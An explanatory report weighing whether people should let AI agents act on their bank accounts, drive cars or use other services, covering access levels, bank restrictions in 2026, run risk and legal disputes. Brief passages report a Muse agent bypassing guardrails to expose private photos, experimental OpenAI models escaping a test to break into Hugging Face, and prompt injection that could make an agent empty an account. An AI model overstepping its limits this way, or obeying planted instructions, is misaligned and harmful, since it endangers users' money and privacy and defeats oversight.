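# Should people give AI systems access to bank accounts, vehicles and other essential services?

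## What it means to give an AI system access

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a person, such as paying a bill or booking a flight, instead of only answering questions. Giving it access means connecting it to the person's bank account, inbox or shopping accounts, or letting it control a car. People have handed chores to software for decades, using standing orders to pay the rent each month and cruise control to hold a car's speed. Those tools each do one fixed thing, but an agent works out its next step as it goes, which makes it much harder to decide how much access to give it.

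The decision quickly became a practical one. In May 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was still training its web-browsing agent, Operator, to refuse banking transactions. By December 2026 OpenAI's newer agent could shop and pay with a customer's card, Meta offered a rival agent largely for free, and the brokerage Robinhood let agents trade shares. Critics of this shift worry about mistakes, fraud and irreversible payments, while supporters cite the hours people lose to chores and, for cars, the deaths that human drivers cause.

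### From a request to a payment

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, offers a working definition of an agent as a system that uses outside tools to pursue a goal for its user. Such a system is built around a language model, a program that takes in text (and often images) and produces more text. A model cannot pay for anything on its own. A second program, the harness, carries out what the model writes. For example, if the model writes a request to open a web page, the harness opens the page and sends the contents back to the model. The agent's tools are whatever the harness can operate. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists a remote browser, a terminal for running code, and connectors to outside services such as Google Drive.

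Suppose a customer types "pay my electricity bill". A typical run goes like this:

1. The agent reads the request along with anything it has stored about the customer, such as the name of the electricity company.
2. It writes a plan: find the bill, check the amount and the due date, make sure the bank balance covers it, pay.
3. It calls a tool. It might search the inbox through a connector, or open the company's website and sign in.
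4. It reads the result. The bill is for $118 and falls due on Friday. If the page fails to load, or shows two accounts where the agent expected one, the agent changes the plan.
5. It enters the payment, presses the button and looks for a confirmation number to report back.

The agent repeats the middle steps as often as the task requires. A connector returns labelled data, so the amount due is marked as such. A browser works with almost any website, but the model must read the page itself and work out where to click, which leaves more room for misreading. Early errors also carry into later steps. An agent that mistakes last month's balance for the amount due will plan around that figure, pay it, and then find a confirmation that matches. The Frontier Model Forum lists such compounding errors among the ways an agent comes to take serious actions outside its intended scope.

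### Levels of access

Read-only access, the least a customer can grant, lets an AI system see account data but not change anything or move money. An agent with this access can report that the electricity bill is due on Friday and that the balance covers it, but the customer has to make the payment. ChatGPT's bank connection is read-only and cannot be used to pay bills, move money, make trades or file taxes, according to OpenAI's help page *Finances in ChatGPT*. Read-only access still carries risk. In Cyber Daily's *Experts highlight the risks of OpenAI's new financial adviser service* (2026), Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, warned that anyone who takes over a ChatGPT account may find the owner's balances, debts, investments and goals gathered in one place.

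Any access beyond read-only gives an agent the power to act, whether by moving money, changing records, sending messages or driving. In the mildest form, the agent prepares an action, such as filling in the $118 and the company's name, then waits for a person to approve it. Muse, the agent that Meta launched in September 2026, handles purchases and outgoing email this way. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), users also choose whether Muse can only read their mail or can send it too, and they can inspect a record of everything it has done and plans to do. A separate system called Sentinel sits between Muse and the internet. It can allow an action, block it or pass it to the user, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported.

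A customer can also let the agent act alone within limits. For example, the agent might pay one electricity company up to $150 a month and ask before paying more. Robinhood's agent products work this way (Robinhood, 2026). An agent that trades gets a separate account and can use only the money the customer deposits there. An agent that shops gets its own virtual card with a spending limit, and the customer can choose whether to approve each purchase. The customer can disconnect the agent or delete the card with a tap. Under Robinhood's terms, the customer bears all the risk of the agent's orders.

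An agent that acts freely can make full use of an account, with no spending cap and no need to ask for approval. The products from OpenAI, Meta and Robinhood are not set up this way by default, but a customer can come close by giving an agent the login to a main account and a vague instruction. OpenAI advises users of its ChatGPT agent against open-ended prompts such as "Check my email and handle everything."

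A software update can move the boundaries between these levels. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published in December 2026, describes the company's agent, Dots, as now less likely to ask for permission the user has already given. This spares users repeated requests, but it also means that a misunderstanding about what the first permission covered matters more.

### Credential sharing and scoped permission

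An agent can access an account in two technical ways, and the choice between them matters about as much as the level of access.

Credential sharing means giving the agent one's own login, so that the service cannot tell the agent from the customer. Its main attraction is that it needs no cooperation from the electricity company or the bank. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reported that Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the American bank Truist, had built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that the bank's own systems could tell their activity from his. But a login rarely gives access to just one thing. A customer who shares a bank password so that an agent can pay $118 has usually also given it the means to move the savings, and if the savings do move, the bank's records will show that the customer moved them. Some banks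 restrict agents partly for this reason.

Scoped permission is revocable access issued to the agent itself and limited to named actions, amounts or times. It applies an old computer security rule called least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires. Google's Agent Payments Protocol is one attempt to apply this rule to shopping. The protocol produces signed records called mandates, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. An "intent mandate" would hold the customer's instruction, such as to pay the electricity company no more than $150 by Friday. A "cart mandate" would record the actual payment of $118, and anyone could compare the two in a dispute. Visa and Mastercard have developed credentials that identify the agent to the merchant.

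Meena Athinathan, who leads banking at the consulting firm Cognizant, told the panel covered by American Banker that under any such scheme, a bank needs to know that it is dealing with the right human, that the right agent is acting for that human, that the agent has permission, and that the customer intended what the agent did. A shared login helps establish only the first of these, at best. Signed mandates establish much more, but even a perfect record of the instruction leaves room for dispute about what the customer meant.

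The products on sale combine the two routes. Muse can use a stored password without showing it to the model, which protects the password from leaking, but the electricity company still receives an ordinary customer login. When Muse then pays with a single-use card number, the payment is closer to scoped permission. OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent was more cautious with passwords. It paused at the login page and asked the user to take over the browser.

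### What people can connect

In May 2026, OpenAI began letting US subscribers on its most expensive individual plan connect their bank accounts to ChatGPT, and it has since extended this to free users in the United States. The data comes through Plaid, a company that links bank accounts to apps, and covers more than 12,000 financial institutions. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that over 200 million people ask ChatGPT about money each month. That figure dates from the launch and doesn't show how many people have linked an account.

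Dots goes further than the bank connection. OpenAI introduced it in September 2026 and extended it to ChatGPT's $20-a-month subscribers worldwide on December 2. It connects to email, calendars, files and more than 10,000 add-ons for services such as Instacart and OpenTable. It can fill in a saved login with the user's approval. In the United States, it can also make purchases, each approved by the user, through a wallet that OpenAI built with American Express, Chase, Mastercard and Visa. RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers. These figures indicate the size of the market for Dots, but not how many people use it.

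Meta designed its AI agent Muse to access apps for email, calendars, payments, health, shopping and the smart home, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026). Muse is available only in the United States so far. Basic use is free, and heavier use costs $20 or $100 a month.

The most reliable figure for actual use comes from finance. In late September, Robinhood (2026) announced that over 150,000 customers had opened agent accounts since May. They had to connect another company's agent themselves, so they were probably keener and more technical than most Robinhood customers. Robinhood has since announced its own agents inside the app.

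Dots can draw on a health add-on in ChatGPT as well as the financial one. Access to government accounts is less clear. An agent with a browser and a saved login could in principle open a tax or benefits portal much as it opens an online shop, unless the agency or the agent's maker blocks it. The user would then be sharing with the agent a login to some of their most sensitive records.

### Cars, and who is driving

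Automated cars fall into two kinds, depending on whether a person on board is responsible for the driving. With driver assistance, the system steers and brakes, but a person in the car must supervise it and is still the driver. If the car runs a red light, that person is responsible. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is driver assistance, despite its name. In a driverless vehicle, no one on board is responsible for the driving. Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries paying passengers in robotaxis of this kind in several American cities. The company that runs the automated system takes over much of the driver's role, though the law on this varies from state to state.

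Engineers use a finer scale from SAE International, a standards body, which grades driving automation from 0 to 5. Driver assistance like Tesla's is Level 2. At Level 3, the car drives itself in set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, but a person must be ready to take over when the system signals. Robotaxis are Level 4.

The levels of access for software agents apply only partly to cars. An electricity payment can wait until the customer has reviewed it, but a car at 60 miles an hour travels 88 feet every second, too fast for anyone to approve each move. A person supervising driver assistance has to catch errors already under way, which is far more demanding than approving a payment, though both are called human oversight.

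### Wrong answers and wrong actions

When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, someone can notice the error before acting on it, but an agent that acts alone removes that chance. A customer who is told the wrong due date for an electricity bill can still check the bill, whereas the money has already gone once an agent pays the wrong company. People do also act on wrong answers and come to harm. Many wrong actions can be corrected, since the electricity company can credit an overpayment and a shop may take back the wrong kettle. Others can't be undone, such as sending an email, deleting a file with no backup, or causing a collision. In early 2025, OpenAI's *Operator System Card* named mistakes that are hard to reverse as a risk of the company's first browsing agent, and called for a confirmation prompt before critical actions.

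An agent's mistakes can also harm people who never chose to use it. A payment that empties a joint account can make a spouse's cheque bounce, and a driving error can injure a pedestrian. Even read-only access can affect other people. In NYU Tandon's *ChatGPT Is Ready to Connect to Your Bank Accounts*, Assistant Professor Rosanna Bellini warned that linking a joint or custodial account can expose a spouse's or child's finances without their consent. The Khaleej Times report describes a similar problem in Meta's own trials of Muse. An employee reported that an agent asked to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party had bypassed its guardrails and exposed someone's personal iCloud photos.

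How much this matters depends partly on reliability, meaning how consistently, robustly and predictably a system does a task, and how bad its failures are. Two agents can have the same average success rate but differ in reliability. For example, each might pay 99 out of 100 electricity bills correctly, but one fails by reporting that it could not sign in, while the other pays the last bill ten times. Only the first is fit to use a bank account unsupervised. Reliability also depends on whether an agent still works after the electricity company redesigns its website, and whether the customer can tell in advance which bills will cause trouble. In June 2026 the Frontier Model Forum still listed standard tests of reliability on sensitive tasks among the field's needs.

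Common sense is the ability to see what matters in an ordinary or unusual situation without being told. Suppose a customer asks a friend to "pay my electricity bill", and the bill is $1,900 when it has never been above $150. The instruction covers this bill, but the friend would still phone before paying, suspecting a misread meter. The friend would also hold off if the bill were for a flat the customer left in March, or if paying today meant that tomorrow's rent payment would fail. People don't write these exceptions into an instruction because there are too many of them and most never happen. Drivers use the same ability when a ball rolls into the road and they brake because a child may be behind it.

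## The case for keeping AI agents from acting, for now

The loudest objections to agents that act have come from banks. In the autumn of 2026, several of the largest American banks stopped outside agents from operating their customers' accounts. In November, the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, argued in a blog post that agents should not yet have any access to financial accounts because risk management for agents is not "sufficiently developed" (quoted in FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*). Most banks are less strict and let agents read a balance but not act on the account.

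### October to December 2026

Banks were uneasy about AI agents before they blocked any. A version of JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* that predates its October announcement required any AI agent on the bank's systems to identify itself, and made the user responsible if the agent misread an instruction. On September 22, a few weeks after Meta launched Muse, six banks including Bank of America, Capital One and NatWest published principles for agents that shop. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reported the banks' warning that agents could increase fraud and disputes, with no clear rule on who pays. Customers seem wary too. In PYMNTS's research, half of Americans had bought something with AI's help, but only 24% of consumers would let an agent both shop and pay.

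On October 13 Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, told analysts that the bank would not let in "just any outside agent" because the risk to clients and the bank was too great. According to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*, a spokeswoman confirmed that the bank does not let third parties log in with a customer's credentials. The next day Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said that a human should authorise money leaving an account. On October 16 Citi announced that outside agents may not log in or transact, and the brokerage Charles Schwab described its own blocks on agents, including Muse. According to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*, Morgan Stanley also blocked outside agents, though it had seen no rogue ones on its platforms.

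Under Wells Fargo's new terms, in force since November 24, customers may use agents at their own risk, and the bank counts whatever an agent does as authorised by the customer, according to The National Law Review (2026). The bank's own summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), is slightly less firm. It says the bank "may" treat an agent's requests as the customer's, and that the bank reserves the right to block particular tools.

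Other banks then combined the two approaches. In November Citi added a clause making customers responsible for what their agents do, and TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reported similar changes at Citizens and PNC. PNC's agreement, effective in December, also bars outside agents from transacting unless PNC specifically permits it, according to a round-up by EURweb. Ally told customers that they are responsible for the AI services they authorise. JPMorgan's version takes effect on January 1, 2027. It is unsettled whether such clauses would survive a legal challenge.

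| Institution | Outside agents that act | What customers can still do | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocked | Share balances and other data through connectors such as Plaid | The National Law Review |
| Citi | Blocked | Share limited read-only data through approved providers | The National Law Review |
| Schwab | Blocked unless authorised | Wait for a read-only connection, now in development | The National Law Review |
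| Bank of America | Restricted while the bank works out liability | Approve payments themselves | IBTimes UK |
| Wells Fargo | Allowed at the customer's risk | Let an agent read and act, unless the bank blocks that tool | Wells Fargo |
| PNC | Barred without PNC's permission | Use whatever PNC specifically permits | EURweb |
| Citizens and Ally | Warnings about responsibility | Use agents at their own risk | EURweb |

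### The banks' argument

The first argument for holding agents back is that a bank cannot tell an agent using a shared login from the customer. Banks added a second check to passwords, such as a code sent to the customer's phone, to confirm that the customer is present. If the customer passes the code to an agent, the check no longer shows who is acting.

Official data connections do not fully solve this. FDX (2026), the standards body for sharing bank data, gives the example of a budgeting company that fetches transactions from a bank every night with a fixed script. The company replaces the script with an AI agent that decides which accounts to query and how to handle errors. The agent uses the credentials that the bank issued for the script, so it looks like the same caller to the bank, but its behaviour is much harder to predict. The agent can also make payments if those credentials allow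 them.

In a survey by Darwinium, a fraud-prevention company with an interest in the answer, 52% of banks could not distinguish good agent traffic from bad, against an average of about 40% across industries. American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* points out that such a bank must either shut out legitimate agents or let some fraudulent ones through. Some agents have also reportedly phoned bank call centres, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the company blocks "tens and twenties" of attempts by agents each week, which he did not consider high. That count leaves out any agents that got through unnoticed.

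A bank that cannot identify the agent has little chance of stopping a bad transfer before the money leaves, and may be unable to recover the money afterwards. JPMorgan warns customers that it may be unable to reverse a transaction they authorised. Bank of America is working with agent makers to prevent cases in which customers cannot trace money an agent has moved. The Bank Policy Institute warns of prompt injection, in which a stranger plants text in material an agent reads to make it follow their instructions. The institute judges the models' resistance to such attacks "not nearly good enough" and argues that one successful attack could let a fraudster empty the account.

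Banks worry more about a fraudster emptying an account than about an occasional late bill. Suppose an agent moves $5,000 from an account paying 0.1% to one paying 4%. The customer gains about $195 a year. If a fraudster empties the account once and nobody refunds the money, the customer loses more than 25 years of those gains. This is a tail loss, a rare loss large enough to outweigh many small gains. Some customers might reasonably take the chance, since on average they come out ahead unless the yearly risk of losing everything is close to 4%. But a bank with a million such customers and a yearly risk of one in a thousand would face about a thousand emptied accounts every year.

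Finally, supporters of waiting argue that nobody yet knows how to manage these risks well. In a comment to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, JPMorgan Chase said that many practices for governing agents are at an early stage and unevenly applied. It added that a firm using someone else's agent may depend on the maker for the information it needs to check that agent. A bank dealing with an agent its customer chose is in an even weaker position, because it has no contract with the maker that would let it demand this information.

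The Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association have asked for voluntary guides to help banks establish which system is acting, what it may do and what records exist, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute and ABA Recommend AI Agent Security Guides*. In April 2026, American bank regulators revised their guidance on the risks of financial models for the first time since 2011 but left out generative and agentic AI, according to XPR Media's press release *A Catastrophic Gap Has Been Identified* (2026).

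All of these reasons could stop applying. Scoped permission would let a bank recognise an agent and cap its spending, and the bank could settle in advance who pays for mistakes. JPMorgan says it is committed to secure connections for agents, but it has set no date for letting them act.

### Many agents moving money at once

Even an agent that makes no mistakes could cause trouble if millions of people had one. Banks lend out much of what customers deposit, often for years, and count on most customers leaving their money alone, which they do partly because they are busy. Daniela Hawkins, a partner at the consulting firm Capco, told Pizzolato in *Do AI agents create disintermediation risk for banks?* that she has no time to fuss over her savings account but an agent would, and that a million such agents would be a material risk to a regional bank. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment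 firm Apollo, expects agents to move money from checking accounts paying about 0.1% into alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%. That would leave banks with fewer cheap deposits to lend.

A steady drain of this kind would hurt banks, but they could slow it by paying more interest. They would have much less time to respond to a run. Suppose a rumour spreads that a bank is in trouble, and a million agents have instructions to keep their owners' savings safe. Many of the agents use the same few models, so they may read the rumour the same way and withdraw the money within minutes. The bank must then sell assets quickly, at a loss, and may fail even if the rumour was false. American law already treats money placed by professional deposit brokers as more likely to be withdrawn, and restricts weak banks from accepting it. An agent can do a broker's work without the bank knowing. At a Senate hearing covered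 by FedScoop, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for a senior Treasury post, what should happen if agents set off a run. She promised to coordinate with bank regulators but named no specific safeguard.

A bank run started by AI agents is still hypothetical, and it is less likely to begin with ordinary households than with businesses. Federal insurance covers the first $250,000 a depositor holds at a bank, so most families would lose nothing by leaving their money there, and a competent agent should take this into account. Runs can also happen without AI. In March 2023, customers pulled $42 billion out of Silicon Valley Bank in a single day, and most of them were businesses with balances far above the insured limit. Agents acting for company treasurers therefore look like the greater danger.

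Forecasts that traditional banks will slowly lose business have a mixed record too. In October 2000 *Business Week* asked on its cover whether traditional banks could survive the internet, and Open Banker's *Who Does the Agent Work For?* notes that none of the internet newcomers survived as independent companies. But those newcomers had to persuade each customer to make the effort of switching, and an AI agent removes most of that effort.

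The risk of fraud and mistakes gives people a reason to keep agents from acting for their own sake. Moving deposits is different, because each customer gains when an agent moves their idle money, and the harm appears only when very many customers do this together. This risk therefore supports rules for banks and agent makers, but gives an individual saver little reason to refuse an agent.

### The banks' own interest

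Critics can reply that banks restrict AI agents to protect their profits. According to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026), JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits on which they pay no interest. Paying 3% would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings. That figure is best read as an upper estimate, since it assumes the banks would have to pay 3% on every dollar, including money that customers keep on hand for next week's bills, but even a fraction of it would be a strong motive. McKinsey's *The end of inertia* traces bank margins on deposits and cards to the gap between what customers could do with their money and what they actually do.

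JPMorgan's conduct strengthens the critics' case. The Paypers reported in *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026) that the bank is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves funds to earn more. The bank had earlier moved to charge companies such as Plaid for access to customer data, another dispute in which security and commercial advantage favored the same policy.

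But banks have also tightened limits on their internal agents, which don't threaten deposits, so profit does not explain everything. After experimental OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, several banks shortened how long their agents may run and cut off their access to passwords and records, according to Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*. Wells Fargo, one of the three banks in the $47 billion estimate, did not impose a general block. Read-only access also still threatens some profits, because an agent that can see idle savings can tell the customer to move them.

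The profit motive matters most where outsiders have to take the banks' word. No bank has suffered an incident like the one at Hugging Face, and the October press reports do not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or customer losses. The case for blocking agents therefore rests on what could happen, as judged by companies that gain from the block. Their judgement is well supported on credential sharing, since anyone can verify the dangers of a shared password, but it is a much weaker reason to refuse every form of payment. An agent with its own credential and permission to pay one electricity company up to $150 a month could not empty an account or start a bank run, provided the bank enforced the limit. Schwab's planned connection would identify the agent and control what it can reach, but would not let it move money. If banks still refuse narrow permissions once they can recognise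 agents reliably, profit will be a more convincing explanation than safety.

### Opposition to driverless vehicles

Opponents of driverless vehicles also want proof before AI systems are given access, and they argue on behalf of people who never agreed to take part. A bank customer can decline to use an agent, but a pedestrian can't choose which cars drive past.

In 2023 Jeanine Nicholson, then San Francisco's fire chief, opposed plans by Waymo and Cruise to expand their paid robotaxi services in the city. Her department had logged dozens of incidents in which driverless cars got in the way of its crews, for example by blocking fire engines or driving into emergency scenes. Crash statistics don't count most of this harm, because a stalled car can delay an ambulance without hitting anyone. California's utilities commission approved the expansion that August. In October the state's motor vehicle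 department suspended the company's driverless permits after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path.

The Teamsters, a union that represents many American truck drivers, has campaigned for laws that would keep a trained person on board heavy driverless trucks. California's legislature passed such a bill in 2023, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The union cites both safety and jobs, so its motives are as open to suspicion as the banks', and its safety claims also need to be checked separately against the evidence. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a coalition of consumer groups and insurers, has less at stake in who does the driving. It wants automated vehicles to have to pass a federal "vision test" before sale, showing that they can detect and respond to what is on the road, much as states check new drivers' eyesight before licensing them.

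## The case for letting people delegate, freely or within limits

American law already allows people to let someone else manage their finances. A father can sign a power of attorney so that his daughter can pay his bills, and an investor can let a broker trade without asking each time. Supporters of AI agents think customers should be just as free to appoint software, but they differ over how quickly. Some say the customer should decide, because the account and the risk belong to the customer. Others would start with read-only access and widen it as evidence grows.

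### The customer's account and the customer's risk

The Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, told federal regulators in *Open banking as pivotal for consumer choice and financial freedom* that "consumers own their accounts and financial data". Meta similarly promises that each user of its Muse agent "decides how much access it gets". Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wants an agent to work "24/7 on your behalf". Such an agent could do little overnight if its owner had to approve each step, so it would need permission to act on its own. Muse, however, asks before it buys anything.

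Institutions already use AI to make decisions about people. *Rise of the KnowMeBots* (2025), an article in a Colorado law journal, proposes that ordinary people should have trusted AI agents of their own that could question and contest those decisions. On this view, a bank that builds its own AI tools but blocks its customers' agents puts those customers at a disadvantage.

The broad version gained some legal support in August 2026. Amazon had sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser includes an assistant that shops on Amazon through the customer's own account. Amazon argued that Perplexity was breaking federal and Californian anti-hacking laws, even with the customer's permission. A trial judge sided with Amazon in March and banned the assistant, but a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, lifted the ban. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites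 Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how the assistant works. It sends screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity, which sends back instructions on where to click. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court therefore held that the customer was the one who "accessed" Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. The digital rights group EFF, the ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute had urged the court to adopt this reading.

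The ruling offers limited protection. It concerned a preliminary ban and left Amazon free to sue for breach of its terms of service. The judges also indicated that the outcome might differ for an agent whose maker's servers contact the website directly. Muse runs on a computer in Meta's cloud, so it may well fall outside the ruling. Amazon has since blocked Muse for violating its terms. The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* (2026) reports that Amazon drew a comparison with food delivery apps, which usually have the restaurant's agreement as well as the diner's. A bank can likewise argue that an agent needs its agreement as well as the customer's, because the agent would be using the bank's computers to reach the customer's money.

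The comparison with human helpers is also imperfect, because the daughter with a power of attorney owes her father legal duties of care and loyalty, and a court can make her repay what she takes. Software has no such duties, and its maker may disclaim responsibility in the small print. Delegating can also put other people at risk, since a wrong payment from a joint account hurts the other holder too. The autonomy argument is therefore strongest for an adult who uses an agent on an account in their name alone, with money that nobody else depends on.

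### Read-only first

The technology investor David Sacks defended a more gradual approach in October 2026, after reports that American banks had found agents inside customer accounts. He wrote that most of these cases involved customers sharing their credentials and were "in no way cyberattacks". According to The Blaze (2026), Sacks urged banks to "support user-directed agents" and called read-only access "a sensible interim step". He said full access with the customer's own login was in "a different risk category" and needed care. He praised American Express for a Muse connection that users can limit or revoke.

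Much of the industry is already at the read-only stage. Instinct, a rival to Muse, added read-only bank connections in November, according to PYMNTS's *Plaid Powers Instinct AI Assistant’s Ability to Have Personalized Financial Conversations* (2026). Plaid, which supplies the link, is working on a way for customers to approve specific actions and has released a tool that helps banks recognise agents. The Paypers' *Plaid launches Agent Detection for AI agents* reports that the tool found 2.3 times as many agent sessions as competing products in tests on live traffic. That is useful progress on the banks' main complaint, though the figure doesn't show how many agents the tool missed.

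Customers seem to want to delegate within limits. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports a survey in which 37% of the heaviest AI users already treated AI as their main tool for managing money, but consumers wanted an agent to ask before completing a purchase.

Limiting an agent to read-only access produces little evidence of how reliably it would act. An agent may report balances correctly for a year and still pay the wrong electricity company on its first attempt. A more informative trial would have the agent prepare each payment for the customer to approve or correct. The share of drafts the customer has to correct, such as one in fifty, would directly estimate how often the agent would have made a mistake alone. The agent could then make small, recoverable payments on its own before anyone trusted it with savings.

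### What delegation is worth

The easiest benefit to price is interest. At the rates that The Paypers took from the Apollo report, the yearly gain before tax from moving $10,000 out of an ordinary checking account is:

- at 3.3%: $10,000 × (3.3% − 0.1%) = $320
- at 5%: $10,000 × (5% − 0.1%) = $490

Many households would gain less. The Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances found a median balance of $8,000 across checking, savings and similar accounts, and part of that is needed for upcoming bills. If half of it is idle and earns 0.1%, moving that half to a higher-paying account would bring in $128 to $196 a year.

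A customer could move savings to a better-paying account without an agent, perhaps in an afternoon, and collect the extra interest every year afterwards. The case for letting an agent do it is that most people don't get round to it. *Testing the Effectiveness of Consumer Financial Disclosure* (Adams, Hunt and colleagues, 2021) reports trials with about 124,000 British savers. Clearer notices about better rates led some of them to switch, but most left their money where it was.

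An agent with the power to act could do the tedious work of switching banks. The National Law Review describes one that finds a better account, transfers the funds, updates the direct-deposit instructions and closes the old account. An agent could do much the same with insurance when a premium rises. Even customers who never use an agent might benefit if banks and insurers had to offer better prices to keep the customers who do.

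Late fees are another avoidable cost. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for household finance, estimated that card issuers charged more than $14 billion in late fees in 2022. At the typical fee of about $32, an agent that prevented three late payments a year would save its owner $96. Automatic payment already prevents most of these fees at no charge, so an agent has to do better, which it can by checking the balance first. Automatic payment will take $118 from an account holding $90 and may trigger an overdraft fee, whereas an agent could wait two days for the customer's wages to arrive. The advantage is greatest for people with little money and irregular income, whom a mistaken payment would also hurt most.

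The time saved is harder to estimate. An agent that saved half an hour a week would free 26 hours a year, but the user would spend some of that time approving its requests and checking its work. Surveys of demand are a poor substitute for measuring the time saved. Abbott's *The AI prompt that could wipe out banks' net interest income* cites a survey by the consulting firm Accenture, his employer, in which 71% of Americans said they would use an AI assistant to manage all their bank accounts. That is hard to reconcile with PYMNTS's research, in which 24% of consumers said they would let an agent both shop and pay. People seem much more willing to get help from an agent than to let it make the payment.

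### Older and disabled people

Without an AI agent, some people would miss bills or depend on a relative. In *Financial Presentation of Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias* (2021), Nicholas and colleagues examined the credit records of more than 80,000 older Americans living alone. Those later diagnosed with dementia were missing more payments than the others up to six years before their diagnosis. The difference was small that early, but it appeared long before most families would think of arranging a power of attorney.

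An agent that paid routine bills could prevent some of this harm. But someone in the early stages of dementia is also likely to have trouble noticing the agent's errors or judging whether to approve a payment. A sensible arrangement might let the agent pay a short list of familiar companies and alert a trusted relative to anything else.

A blind customer may have good judgement but face a bank website that works badly with a screen reader. Without an agent, that customer might have to ask a neighbour to read out a statement. The neighbour would see everything on it and could misuse the login. For people who already rely on others, the fair comparison is between an agent and a human helper, rather than between an agent and a customer acting alone, as critics often have it.

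Driverless cars offer the same people a larger gain. In 2015 Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through Austin in a Google car with no steering wheel or pedals. The US Bureau of Transportation Statistics estimated in 2017 that 25.5 million Americans had a disability that made travel outside the home difficult. People who can't drive can travel alone by car only if the car drives itself. Driverless cars would also give commuters back the time they spend driving, and the average American commute takes about 27 minutes each way.

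Most advocates of driverless vehicles argue mainly that they would save lives. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, argued in the New York Times in December 2025 that Waymo's crash record made wider use of driverless cars a matter of public health. If driverless vehicles did all the driving and cut deaths by only a tenth, they would save nearly 4,000 lives a year. A few thousand robotaxis, however safe, can save only a small fraction of that number.

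This argument rests on safety, whereas the one about bank accounts rests on the user's freedom to choose. One complaint is that pedestrians never agreed to share the road with driverless cars, but they never agreed to share it with drunk or tired drivers either. They would gain from a safer driver whether or not they ever rode in a robotaxi. If the safety claim fails, though, a passenger's wish to delegate the driving does not justify exposing anyone else to the car.

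### Section 1033

For bank accounts, the legal dispute over delegation has centred on Section 1033 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, which entitles consumers to their own financial data on request. The Act defines a consumer as an individual or "an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of an individual". "Agent" here has its older legal meaning of someone who acts for another. If the company behind an AI agent counts as a customer's representative, the bank must share the customer's data with that company. Otherwise the bank has much more freedom to refuse.

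Under a rule the CFPB issued in October 2024, a company could access a customer's bank data as their representative if it got the customer's express consent and followed rules on how it used the data. Banks could not charge for access. The CFPB estimated that more than 100 million consumers had already shared data through such companies. But the bureau reopened the issue under new leadership, asking in *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025) whether a representative must be a fiduciary, who has a legal duty to put the customer's interests first.

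Supporters of open banking, in which banks share data at the customer's request, answered that the word should keep its ordinary meaning. They included FDATA, a trade group for companies that use such data, and a group of state officials writing through the State Financial Officers Foundation (2025). Fifty-two consumer and advocacy groups agreed in a comment published by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025). They would accept any company that a consumer "knowingly and explicitly authorizes", but they tied this to the 2024 rule's protections. Under that rule, a company may not reuse the data for other purposes, its permission expires after a year, and it must delete the data once permission ends.

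The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, read the law more narrowly. It argued that because "representative" follows "agent" and "trustee" in the law's list, the word should mean someone with similar duties, such as the holder of a power of attorney. In a letter covered by PYMNTS, the Consumer Bankers Association made the related argument that data companies have a commercial relationship with consumers and often profit from their data.

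Cato's reading fits the list well, but it makes the word "representative" nearly redundant, since agents and trustees already have fiduciary duties. It could also weaken customer protection. The consumer groups warned that if the rule does not cover these companies, its limits on collecting and keeping data will not bind them, even when they log in with a customer's password. A better compromise might be to accept the companies as representatives and impose a duty of loyalty on them.

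AI agents don't fit either reading well. An agent built into a budgeting app can work under the app's existing agreements with banks. FDX contrasts this with a general-purpose assistant, which operates outside any existing framework when a customer points it at the bank's website.

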